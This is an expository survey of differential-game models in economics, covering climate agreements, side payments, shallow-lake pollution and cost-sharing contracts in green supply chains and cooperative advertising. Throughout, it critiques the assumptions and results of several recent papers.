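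In the best equilibrium from today's stock, the powers emit an average of about 9 billion tonnes a year for 13 years, until the stock reaches 0.61 trillion tonnes, and then cut their combined emissions to about 0.6 billion tonnes a year. With the linear rule, emissions decline gradually and the stock eventually reaches about 3.7 trillion tonnes. The linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the welfare gain that full cooperation would bring over business as usual, while the best equilibrium for each starting stock achieves between 80% and 100% of that gain.

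The theory implies that the linear equilibrium ranks last among those with a continuous value, but the percentages, the 13 years and the size of the cut all depend on the calibration. The discount rate matters a great deal. At a rate of 0.5%, with the other parameters unchanged, the efficient stock would be 0.4 trillion tonnes instead of 1 trillion. This is less than the world has already emitted, so there would be no case for letting the stock grow. In the linear equilibrium, the stock would end at about 2.2 trillion tonnes.

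Cutting emissions by more than 90% overnight is also possible only because the model has no power stations or cars to replace. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge this, but including this equipment would make each country's emissions a state variable too, which their method cannot yet handle. Even so, they suggest that agreeing on a radical cut at a set target may give countries better incentives than agreeing on gradual reductions.

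Identical players are another strong assumption. Boucekkine and colleagues model a global North and South that can differ in technology, patience and exposure to climate damage. In their numerical example, the South emits more than the North if both are equally vulnerable. If the South is more vulnerable, the North emits more, and total emissions are higher.

### Paying a country to stay in an agreement

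When countries differ, the joint optimum may leave one of them worse off. Suppose that in the two-country example, a downstream country suffers all the damage, with $b = 0.06$, and an upstream country suffers none. Total damage is the same as before, so the best joint plan does not change.

Without an agreement, the upstream country emits 1 forever, which is worth 10 to it. The downstream country's best response is to clean up part of the pollution at its own expense (negative emissions in the model). Starting with no pollution, its value is −20. The joint plan raises the total from −10 to 2.9. But the upstream country's production under the plan is worth only 2.7, so it will refuse unless the downstream country pays it. If the two countries split the gain of 12.9 equally, the payments must have a present value of 13.8.

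The timing of these payments matters as much as their total. If the downstream country paid the whole 13.8 on signing, the upstream country could leave the next day and raise its future payoff from 2.7 to 10.

In the late 1970s the Leningrad mathematician Leon Petrosyan proposed a condition that rules this out. At every later date, what each country still has to receive should equal the share it would get if the two negotiated afresh from the current stock by the same principle. Let $\xi_i(S)$ be country $i$'s share when the stock is $S$. Its income at each moment must then be

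$$B_i = r\,\xi_i(S) - \xi_i'(S)\,\frac{dS}{dt},$$

which is the interest on its share minus the rate at which the share is growing. The side payment is the difference between $B_i$ and what the country earns under the joint plan.

In the example, the downstream country should pay 0.37 a year at first and 0.74 a year in the long run. The payment rises mainly because the upstream country gives up more production as the stock of pollution grows. A constant payment of 0.69 a year has the same present value. With constant payments, the upstream country would not leave the agreement, but in the long run its remaining share would be worth 15.9, while an equal split at that point would give it 16.9, so it would have grounds to ask for new negotiations.

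Petrosyan and David Yeung later extended the approach to pollution that changes partly at random. *Consistent Solution for a Cooperative Differential Game* criticises the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for not guaranteeing that its members would be better off throughout its duration, which left them with no lasting reason to stay committed.

With more than two countries, the stability of an agreement also depends on what the others do when one leaves. A country loses a lot by leaving if the agreement then collapses. If the rest go on cooperating, it benefits from their restraint without limiting its own emissions, and a large agreement is much harder to sustain.

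A tax could replace side payments between identical countries if somebody had the power to collect it. In the original example, where both countries suffer equally, suppose both follow fixed plans. A tax on each unit of emissions that starts at 0.31 and rises to 0.44 would then make them choose the cooperative path, provided that any refund does not depend on a country's own emissions. The tax equals the damage each unit does to the other country. Countries that react to the stock would need a different tax, because each also expects the other to respond to its emissions by emitting less.

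In *Strategic pollution control under free trade*, Nkuiya and Plantinga (2021) found equilibria in which governments that each set their own pollution tax, without an agreement, tax more heavily than they would if they cooperated, at least in the short term. Under the nonlinear rules they studied, countries can harm themselves with high taxes and low production even when there is little pollution.

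Countries can also make their emissions depend directly on what the others emit. Researchers usually design such *incentive strategies* to reproduce the joint optimum exactly, but the threats involved may not be credible. *Does Flexibility Facilitate Sustainability of Cooperation Over Time* relaxes the requirement of exact reproduction and lets the strategies depend on the stock as well as on both players' actions.

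The equilibria with sudden cuts need neither payments nor a tax collector, so Jaakkola and Wagener see climate talks as a way to choose among them. But if the stock rose above the target, all the countries would prefer to call off the punishment and agree on a new target. A country that expects this has less reason to avoid overshooting.

### A lake that may not recover

So far nature has removed a fixed share of the pollution each year, so the stock always falls once emissions stop. Shallow lakes can behave differently. Phosphorus from farmland collects in the mud at the bottom, and a polluted lake releases it back into the water. If $P$ is the phosphorus in the water, $L$ the amount that flows in and $M$ the amount in the mud, the version that Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2026), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, solve is

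$$\frac{dP}{dt} = L - 0.85P + 0.019M\,\frac{P^2}{P^2+2.4^2} .$$

The last term is the release from the mud. It is small in a clean lake, rises steeply as $P$ approaches 2.4, and then levels off.

With $M = 179$, a lake that starts clean stays fairly clean as long as the inflow is below 0.347. Just above that, $P$ climbs from 0.98 to about 2.45. The lake then recovers only when the inflow drops below about 0.305, so reducing it to 0.34 is not enough.

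With $M = 240$, the damage can be permanent. Once $P$ exceeds 1.48, the mud releases phosphorus faster than the lake loses it, and $P$ settles at 3.88 or higher even if nobody adds any more.

The coefficients come from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where the estimated exponent is 8. Cai and colleagues chose 2 to simplify the calculations and expect the same qualitative behaviour, but the thresholds above are not forecasts for the lake.

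When several farming communities share the lake, each gains $\ln L_i$ from its own inflow and loses an amount proportional to $P^2$. Whether it is best to restore the lake or give it up can depend on its starting state. A *Skiba point* is a starting state that separates these two cases, where both choices are equally good. The best inflow jumps there and the value function has a kink, so many standard numerical methods fail. Earlier researchers solved the feedback game for a fixed amount of mud, at first only for part of the possible range of $P$. Cai and colleagues also solved it for mud that builds up and decays.

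Their method starts with a guess for both the value function and the users' common rule, and repeats two steps:

1. At each point on a grid, use the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation to work out the inflow that fits the current value function. If several inflows fit, take the one closest to the previous rule, or, near the end of the calculation, the one that best matches the slope of the value function.
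2. Simulate the lake from each grid point under the new rule, add up the discounted payoffs, and move the value function halfway towards the result.

They used 601 grid points when the mud was fixed and 40,401 when it could change, and solved games with two and three users. These are the levels of phosphorus at which the lake can settle with fixed mud:

| | Cooperation | Fixed plans | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
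| $M=179$, two users | 0.85 | 0.95 or 3.81 | 0.88 |
| $M=179$, three users | 0.85 | 0.99 or 4.56 | 0.92 |
| $M=240$, two users | 0.60 or 4.65 | 0.63 or 5.28 | 0.62 or 4.68 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the outcome depends on the starting state. With $M = 179$, users who react to the state of the lake always restore it, whereas users with fixed plans leave a badly polluted lake as it is. If the mud can also change, two users with feedback rules end at 0.81, close to the cooperative outcome of 0.78. Three users with fixed plans always end with a polluted lake.

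This ranking is the reverse of that in the linear example, where reactions made pollution worse. The feedback rules for the lake have a jump, much like those of Jaakkola and Wagener. The users add a lot of phosphorus while the lake is cleaner than its steady state and cut back abruptly when it reaches that state.

Cai and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing the rule with the slope of the value function at 100 randomly chosen states with fixed mud and 10,000 with changing mud. The two agreed closely except near the jumps, where the slope does not exist. With changing mud, they often agreed to only two digits in the most polluted part of the range.

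A more serious reservation is that the method finds only one equilibrium, which may depend on the initial guess. Cai and colleagues note that other equilibria may exist and that theirs may not be the best. They suggest that users who followed the feedback strategy could come close to the cooperative result without regulation. But the users would have to coordinate on this equilibrium, and some of the others may be much worse.

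Nkuiya and Plantinga cite a little evidence on what people do, from a 2017 laboratory experiment with shared resources. The steady states were commonly within the range that nonlinear rules can support, but this range is wide. In the two-country pollution game, smooth nonlinear rules can support any stock from just above 2.86 to just below 20, which includes the steady states for both fixed plans and linear rules.

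## Manufacturers and retailers selling greener products

The equation for a stock of pollution can also describe something that firms want to build up. In 1962 the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow treated advertising as an investment in *goodwill*, a stock of brand reputation that raises sales and wears away with time:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = e - \delta G .$$

Here $G$ is goodwill, $e$ the firm's effort and $\delta$ the decay rate. If $\delta$ is 0.4 a year, a firm that stops its effort loses a third of its goodwill in the first year. Artzrouni and Cassagnard note that economists soon saw that the stock could also be a person's skills or health. In most games about green supply chains, $e$ is a manufacturer's effort to make a product greener, and a retailer sets the price or promotes the product.

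These games descend from models of *cooperative advertising*, in which a manufacturer pays part of a retailer's advertising bill. A retailer ignores what its advertisements earn the manufacturer, so without help it advertises less than would be best for the two together. Such programmes financed about $50 billion of media advertising, according to a 2008 industry directory cited in *Co-Op Advertising in Dynamic Retail Oligopolies* (He, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2012). Nearly all the dynamic models that Steffen Jørgensen and Georges Zaccour surveyed in *Cooperative Advertising in Marketing Channels* (2013) were variations on Nerlove and Arrow's.

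### A retailer that pays for greener products

Suppose a manufacturer and a retailer each earn a fixed margin of 1 on every unit sold. The manufacturer's green effort costs $e^2/2$ a year. Each unit of goodwill adds 0.5 to yearly demand, goodwill decays at a rate of 0.4, and the discount rate is 0.1. One unit of effort then adds $0.5/(0.1+0.4) = 1$ unit of demand, with future sales discounted.

The retailer leads in a Stackelberg game by announcing the share $\varphi$ of the cost that it will pay. The manufacturer then maximises

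$$\int_0^\infty e^{-0.1t}\left[0.5\,G - (1-\varphi)\tfrac12 e^2\right]dt .$$

The costate of goodwill is 1, so the manufacturer chooses effort $e = 1/(1-\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is the share of the cost paid by the retailer. The retailer anticipates this choice. It earns $e - \varphi e^2/2$ from a year's effort, which becomes $1.5e - e^2/2$ after substituting $\varphi = 1-1/e$. This is greatest at $e = 1.5$, where the retailer pays one third of the cost. A merged firm would count both margins, maximise $2e - e^2/2$ and choose $e = 2$.

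| | Effort | Long-run goodwill | Manufacturer's profit | Retailer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Retailer pays one third | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| Retailer pays half | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Merged firm | 2 | 5 | – | – | 2 |

The profits are from one year's effort, including discounted later sales. By paying half the cost of the effort, the retailer could get as much effort as a merged firm would make, but it would keep none of the gain. The manufacturer would have to give the retailer at least 0.125 a year in return, which the manufacturer could afford.

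If the leader's margin is $m_L$ and the follower's is $m_F$, the same steps give a best share of

$$\varphi = \frac{2m_L - m_F}{2m_L + m_F},$$

or zero if the leader's margin is less than half the follower's. The decay rate, the discount rate and the effect of goodwill on demand all cancel out.

### Promises a leader would like to break

Goodwill enters the model linearly, so the open-loop and feedback solutions coincide, as in the cellar with proportional damage. Researchers can solve the model with a few lines of algebra instead of a system of differential equations. They can add a government, more firms or more kinds of effort and still get explicit formulas, which helps explain why the model is popular.

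In an open-loop Stackelberg game, like the one in Glizer and Turetsky's *Suboptimal open-loop solution of a Stackelberg linear-quadratic differential game with cheap control* (2025), the leader announces a plan for the whole game at the start. This normally adds a complication, because the leader may prefer another plan once the follower has acted on the announcement. A retailer might promise a high wholesale price for next year so that the manufacturer invests now, and then want to pay less once the investment has built the reputation.

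This temptation appears in the mathematics of the leader's problem, which includes the follower's costate because the follower's effort today depends on what it expects later. That costate has an extra multiplier, which starts at zero and measures how far earlier promises bind the leader. A leader free to start again would reset the multiplier to zero and change the plan. *Co-Op Advertising with Two Competing Retailers* notes that researchers often obtain only an open-loop solution, which is generally time inconsistent for this reason.

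In the example, the retailer cannot change the manufacturer's current effort by promising a particular share later, because that effort depends only on the share the retailer pays now and on a costate the retailer cannot influence.

This works partly because margins are fixed. If the retailer chose the price $p$ and demand were $a - p + G$, more goodwill would raise both the retailer's price and its sales. Its profit would then grow with the square of goodwill, and its best share of the bill would change with goodwill. Some modellers use the demand function $(a-p)\,G$ instead, because the retailer's best price is then the same at every level of goodwill.

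### Another demand equation, another answer

He and colleagues replace goodwill with market share. The retailer's share follows Sorger's square-root equation, with extra terms for customers who drift away, and the manufacturer leads by setting a subsidy rate for the retailer's advertising. The best rate has the same form as before,

$$\theta = \frac{2V' - V_1'}{2V' + V_1'},$$

but $V'$ and $V_1'$ are now what an extra bit of market share is worth to the manufacturer and to the retailer. Their ratio need not equal the ratio of the margins.

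This changes the conditions under which the manufacturer should help the retailer at all. In the goodwill model, the manufacturer's margin must be more than half the retailer's. *Cooperative Advertising and Pricing in a Dynamic Stochastic Supply Chain* (He, Prasad and Sethi, 2009) shows that in a market-share model with a single retailer, patient firms and little decay, the manufacturer's margin must exceed the retailer's. If the retailer has one identical rival, two thirds of the retailer's margin is enough. With more rivals, support starts to fall again.

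Two firms with equal margins would therefore share the advertising cost in the first and third cases but not in the second. The single retailer has a limited market and will pursue the remaining customers even without a subsidy, so a subsidy mostly brings forward sales that the manufacturer would have had later. The retailer's advertising is worth more to the manufacturer when a rival can take customers back.

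Real contracts often provide larger subsidies than the formula suggests. *Variations in the contractual terms of cooperative advertising contracts* analyses 2,156 plans. The average subsidy was 74% for consumer goods and 88% for convenience goods such as bread and toothpaste, according to figures quoted by He and colleagues. The goodwill formula gives 74% only if the manufacturer's margin is 3.4 times the retailer's, and 88% only if it is about eight times the retailer's.

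The contracts also contain an *accrual rate*, which limits the total reimbursement to a percentage of what the retailer buys. A retailer that has reached the limit pays for any further advertising itself, so even a high subsidy rate may not encourage it to advertise more. Most of the models omit this limit.

### Customers who remember prices

*Research on Consumer Behavior-Driven Collaborative Mechanism of Green Supply Chain* (2025) adds a second state, the *reference price* $R$ that customers consider reasonable. The manufacturer chooses the greenness $g$ of the product and the retailer its sales effort $s$, while the actual price $p$ stays fixed:

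$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \theta g + \tau s + m(R-p) - \delta G, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \beta(p-R) + \mu g + \upsilon s .$$

The price customers expect to pay, $R$, gradually adjusts toward the actual price, $p$, but greenness and promotion raise it. Demand rises with goodwill, greenness, promotion and the gap $R-p$. The manufacturer moves first and pays part of the retailer's promotion costs.

Both state variables enter linearly, so the optimal effort levels are constant. With equal margins, the manufacturer pays one third of the cost, as in the simple example. The psychology affects how much effort is worthwhile but not how the cost is shared.

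The study's headline result is that the reference price settles well above the selling price. In the steady state,

$$R = p + \frac{\mu g + \upsilon s}{\beta},$$

which is above $p$ whenever anyone makes an effort. The study calls this an explanation of why green products command higher prices, but it follows directly from the assumption that effort raises the reference price.

A two-way subsidy, in which each firm pays part of the other's costs, can reproduce the choices of a merged firm, provided each firm's share of every cost equals its share of the combined margin. One firm can still lose from the arrangement. If the manufacturer's margin is 2, the retailer's is 1 and both kinds of effort work equally well, then in units where a merged firm would earn 9, the two-way subsidy raises total profit from 8.375 to 9 but lowers the retailer's from 3.25 to 3. The manufacturer would therefore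 have to compensate the retailer. In the model, the two-way subsidy cannot outperform full integration, which already maximises total profit, although the paper's conclusion says it can.

The choice of parameters is odd too. The study cites a Chinese survey in which 82% of respondents said that low-carbon information influenced their purchases, 69% said that positive information made them more willing to buy, and 60% saw no significant price difference. It then sets three demand coefficients to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. These look like the survey percentages, rounded, with the last one subtracted from 100. But the share of respondents who agree with a statement does not measure how much a firm's sales rise when it makes more effort.

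### Carbon allowances for a car manufacturer

In Cheng, Yao and Wang (2023), in *Differential Game Analysis for Cooperation Models in Automotive Supply Chain*, a car manufacturer receives a quota of carbon allowances and can trade them. Its efforts to cut emissions and its retailers' promotion build a low-carbon reputation, which follows the Nerlove-Arrow equation. Demand is this reputation multiplied by a function of the retail prices. If $E$ is the manufacturer's effort and $Q$ total sales, each car emits $1-\omega E$, and the manufacturer has

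$$F_0 - (1-\omega E)\,Q$$

allowances left to sell, or must buy some if this is negative. It leads by announcing its own effort and a subsidy for the retailers' promotion.

Here the manufacturer's profit includes a term that multiplies its effort by its reputation, the state variable. A cleaner design saves allowances on every car sold, so it is worth more to a manufacturer with a good reputation and large sales. The manufacturer's effort therefore rises with its reputation, and its value function is quadratic.

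The price of allowances rewards cleaner cars, but it also makes a good reputation less valuable, because each extra sale uses up allowances. The quota $F_0$ affects no decision, so a government that doubled it would give the manufacturer money without making cars cleaner.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer and the retailers all do better with the subsidy than without it. However, the model calculates the retailers' profits without subtracting what they pay the manufacturer for the cars. This overstates the profits of the whole chain and means that the wholesale price has no effect on what customers pay.

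### Governments as leaders

*Research on the new energy transformation strategy of the automobile industry* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the goodwill equation to the shift to electric vehicles. The state variable is an index of how far the industry has progressed. Makers of conventional cars, electric-vehicle firms and a local government contribute effort and share the resulting revenue, with 30% for each group of firms and 40% for the government. The government moves first by offering to pay part of the firms' costs.

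In the simulation, each unit of effort adds 3 to revenue immediately and 4 later through the index, and effort $e$ costs $e^2$. A player who receives a share $\omega$ of the revenue therefore chooses $e = 3.5\,\omega$. Under the cost-sharing formula, the government should pay $(0.8-0.3)/(0.8+0.3) = 45\%$ of the firms' costs.

| | Effort of each group of firms | Government's effort | Long-run index |
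|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 1.05 | 1.40 | 35 |
| Government pays 45% | 1.93 | 1.40 | 52.5 |
| One joint decision-maker | 3.50 | 3.50 | 105 |

One of the paper's stated contributions is to distinguish conventional car makers from electric-vehicle firms, because the two groups face different obstacles. Yet the simulation gives both groups the same parameters, so they behave identically.

The paper also finds that the industry changes more when the firms keep less of the revenue, because the government then has a stronger reason to subsidise them. The formula implies that firms that kept almost none of it would make the full cooperative effort, with the government paying nearly all their costs. This assumes that the government receives whatever revenue the firms don't keep.

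Li and colleagues accompany their model with a case study of the Chinese manufacturer Changan. Between 2019 and 2024, its revenue rose from 70.6 billion to 159.7 billion yuan and its research spending from 4.5 billion to 10.1 billion. Research spending was about 6.3% of revenue in both years. They do not compare Changan with a similar firm that received less support, so the case study cannot show what subsidies achieved. They present it as an illustration rather than an econometric test.

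Chen and Li (2025), in *Incentive Contracts and Optimal Green Technology Choice*, compare two kinds of subsidy, again with the government as leader. The state variable is the carbon dioxide accumulated in a region. A green fund pays firms for each unit of emissions avoided, and a technology subsidy pays them in proportion to their output of low-carbon products. They find that the technology subsidy alone reduces emissions most efficiently, the green fund alone gives firms the highest income, and a mixture of the two controls pollution best.

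For a firm making low-carbon products, though, the two subsidies are equivalent. Each product avoids a fixed amount of emissions, so a payment per unit of emissions avoided is also a payment per product. Any difference must come from other assumptions, such as the coefficient for technology transfer in the government's payoff.

The technology-only case has a further problem. Damage is proportional to the stock of carbon, so a constant subsidy satisfies the government's Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Chen and Li instead use a solution in which the subsidy rises with the stock. Low-carbon products still emit some carbon, and substituting this rule into the equation of motion shows that the stock grows without limit.

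### Sharing the cost of search advertisements

A comparison from outside the green sector uses the same kind of contract. In Li, Li and Feng (2025), in *Dynamic Cooperative Strategies in Search Engine Advertising Market*, a manufacturer buys search advertisements itself and also pays part of a retailer's bill. Their joint market share $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (\rho_1 q_1 u_1 + \rho_M q_M v)\sqrt{1-x} - \rho_2 q_2 u_2\sqrt{x} .$$

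The retailer's effort is $u_1$, the manufacturer's is $v$, and that of any competing retailer is $u_2$. Each $q$ is a *quality score*, the search engine's rating of an advertisement, which affects the advertisement's cost and position. The contract has a final date, so the value of market share falls to zero as that date approaches, and the equations have to be solved numerically.

Without a rival, the manufacturer pays no subsidy if its partner's quality score is high and its own is low. With a rival, it always pays one, and never less than it would without a rival. The subsidy that is best for the manufacturer and retailer together is generally higher than the one the manufacturer chooses. When one partner has a better quality score, it advertises more, and the other tends to rely on that and advertise less.

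Li and colleagues chose a finite horizon because search campaigns and contracts are short. But they set the horizon to 100 periods and the discount rate to 0.05 per period, which means a 5% daily discount rate if a period is a day, or a 100-year contract if it is a year. They also report that 45% of retailers leave some of their cooperative funds unspent, apparently because claiming them takes too much time, but in their model a retailer always claims the money.

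### When cooperation wins by construction

No simulation is needed to show that cooperation gives the highest total profit. A single decision-maker who maximises the total could always copy what the separate firms do, so it cannot do worse. The proof in the electric-vehicle paper uses this argument. The comparison also leaves out the costs of real mergers and contracts, such as those of negotiating and of checking how much a partner spent on being green.

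Greener products do not necessarily reduce pollution. If effort cuts emissions per product by 10% and raises sales by 15%, total emissions rise by 3.5%, unless the new customers would otherwise have bought something dirtier. The reference-price and electric-vehicle models do not track emissions, so they cannot show whether this happens.

Defenders of such models can reply that the models are meant to rank contracts and reveal mechanisms, which does not require realistic numbers. The one-third rule, for example, holds for any decay rate, so a wrong guess about how quickly customers forget does not affect it. The model also shows why the partner with the larger margin should pay more, and why a contract that raises total profit can still make one partner worse off.

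This defence works for results that hold across all parameter values, but even those results can change with the model. The square-root equation already moved the point at which sharing begins. Karray, Martín-Herrán and Zaccour (2017), in *Assessing the profitability of cooperative advertising programs in competing channels*, find that competition between whole supply chains can even reverse the ranking, so that every firm earns less with cooperative advertising than without it. Each manufacturer gains by subsidising its own retailer's advertising, but when all of them do so, much of the extra advertising cancels out.

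Researchers have tested some parts of the theory against data. *An Empirical Analysis of the Optimal Advertising Policy* estimated a model based on the goodwill of a firm and its competitors and found it consistent with the data. Besides the cola and beer studies, He and colleagues list similar work on detergents and Italian cars. These studies support the equations of motion for advertising, but they do not test whether partners choose the predicted cost shares or whether green effort builds reputation in the same way.

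The reference-price study compares its results with consumer surveys, including one of 231 people in Vietnam. Such surveys can show that environmental concern influences purchases, but not how fast a reputation decays or how firms respond to a subsidy.

A direct test of the cost-sharing formula would check whether the payer's share rises with its margin relative to its partner's. *An exploratory analysis of the determinants of cooperative advertising participation rates* (Nagler, 2006) comes close to this, using data on 2,286 brands and average margins for manufacturers and retailers. The formula gives a slightly different share for every pair of margins, but the participation rates in these data take only certain distinct values, so Nagler used statistical methods for discrete choices. A similar data set for green investment would need to record each partner's margin, its spending on greener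 products and the share of that spending the other firm paid.
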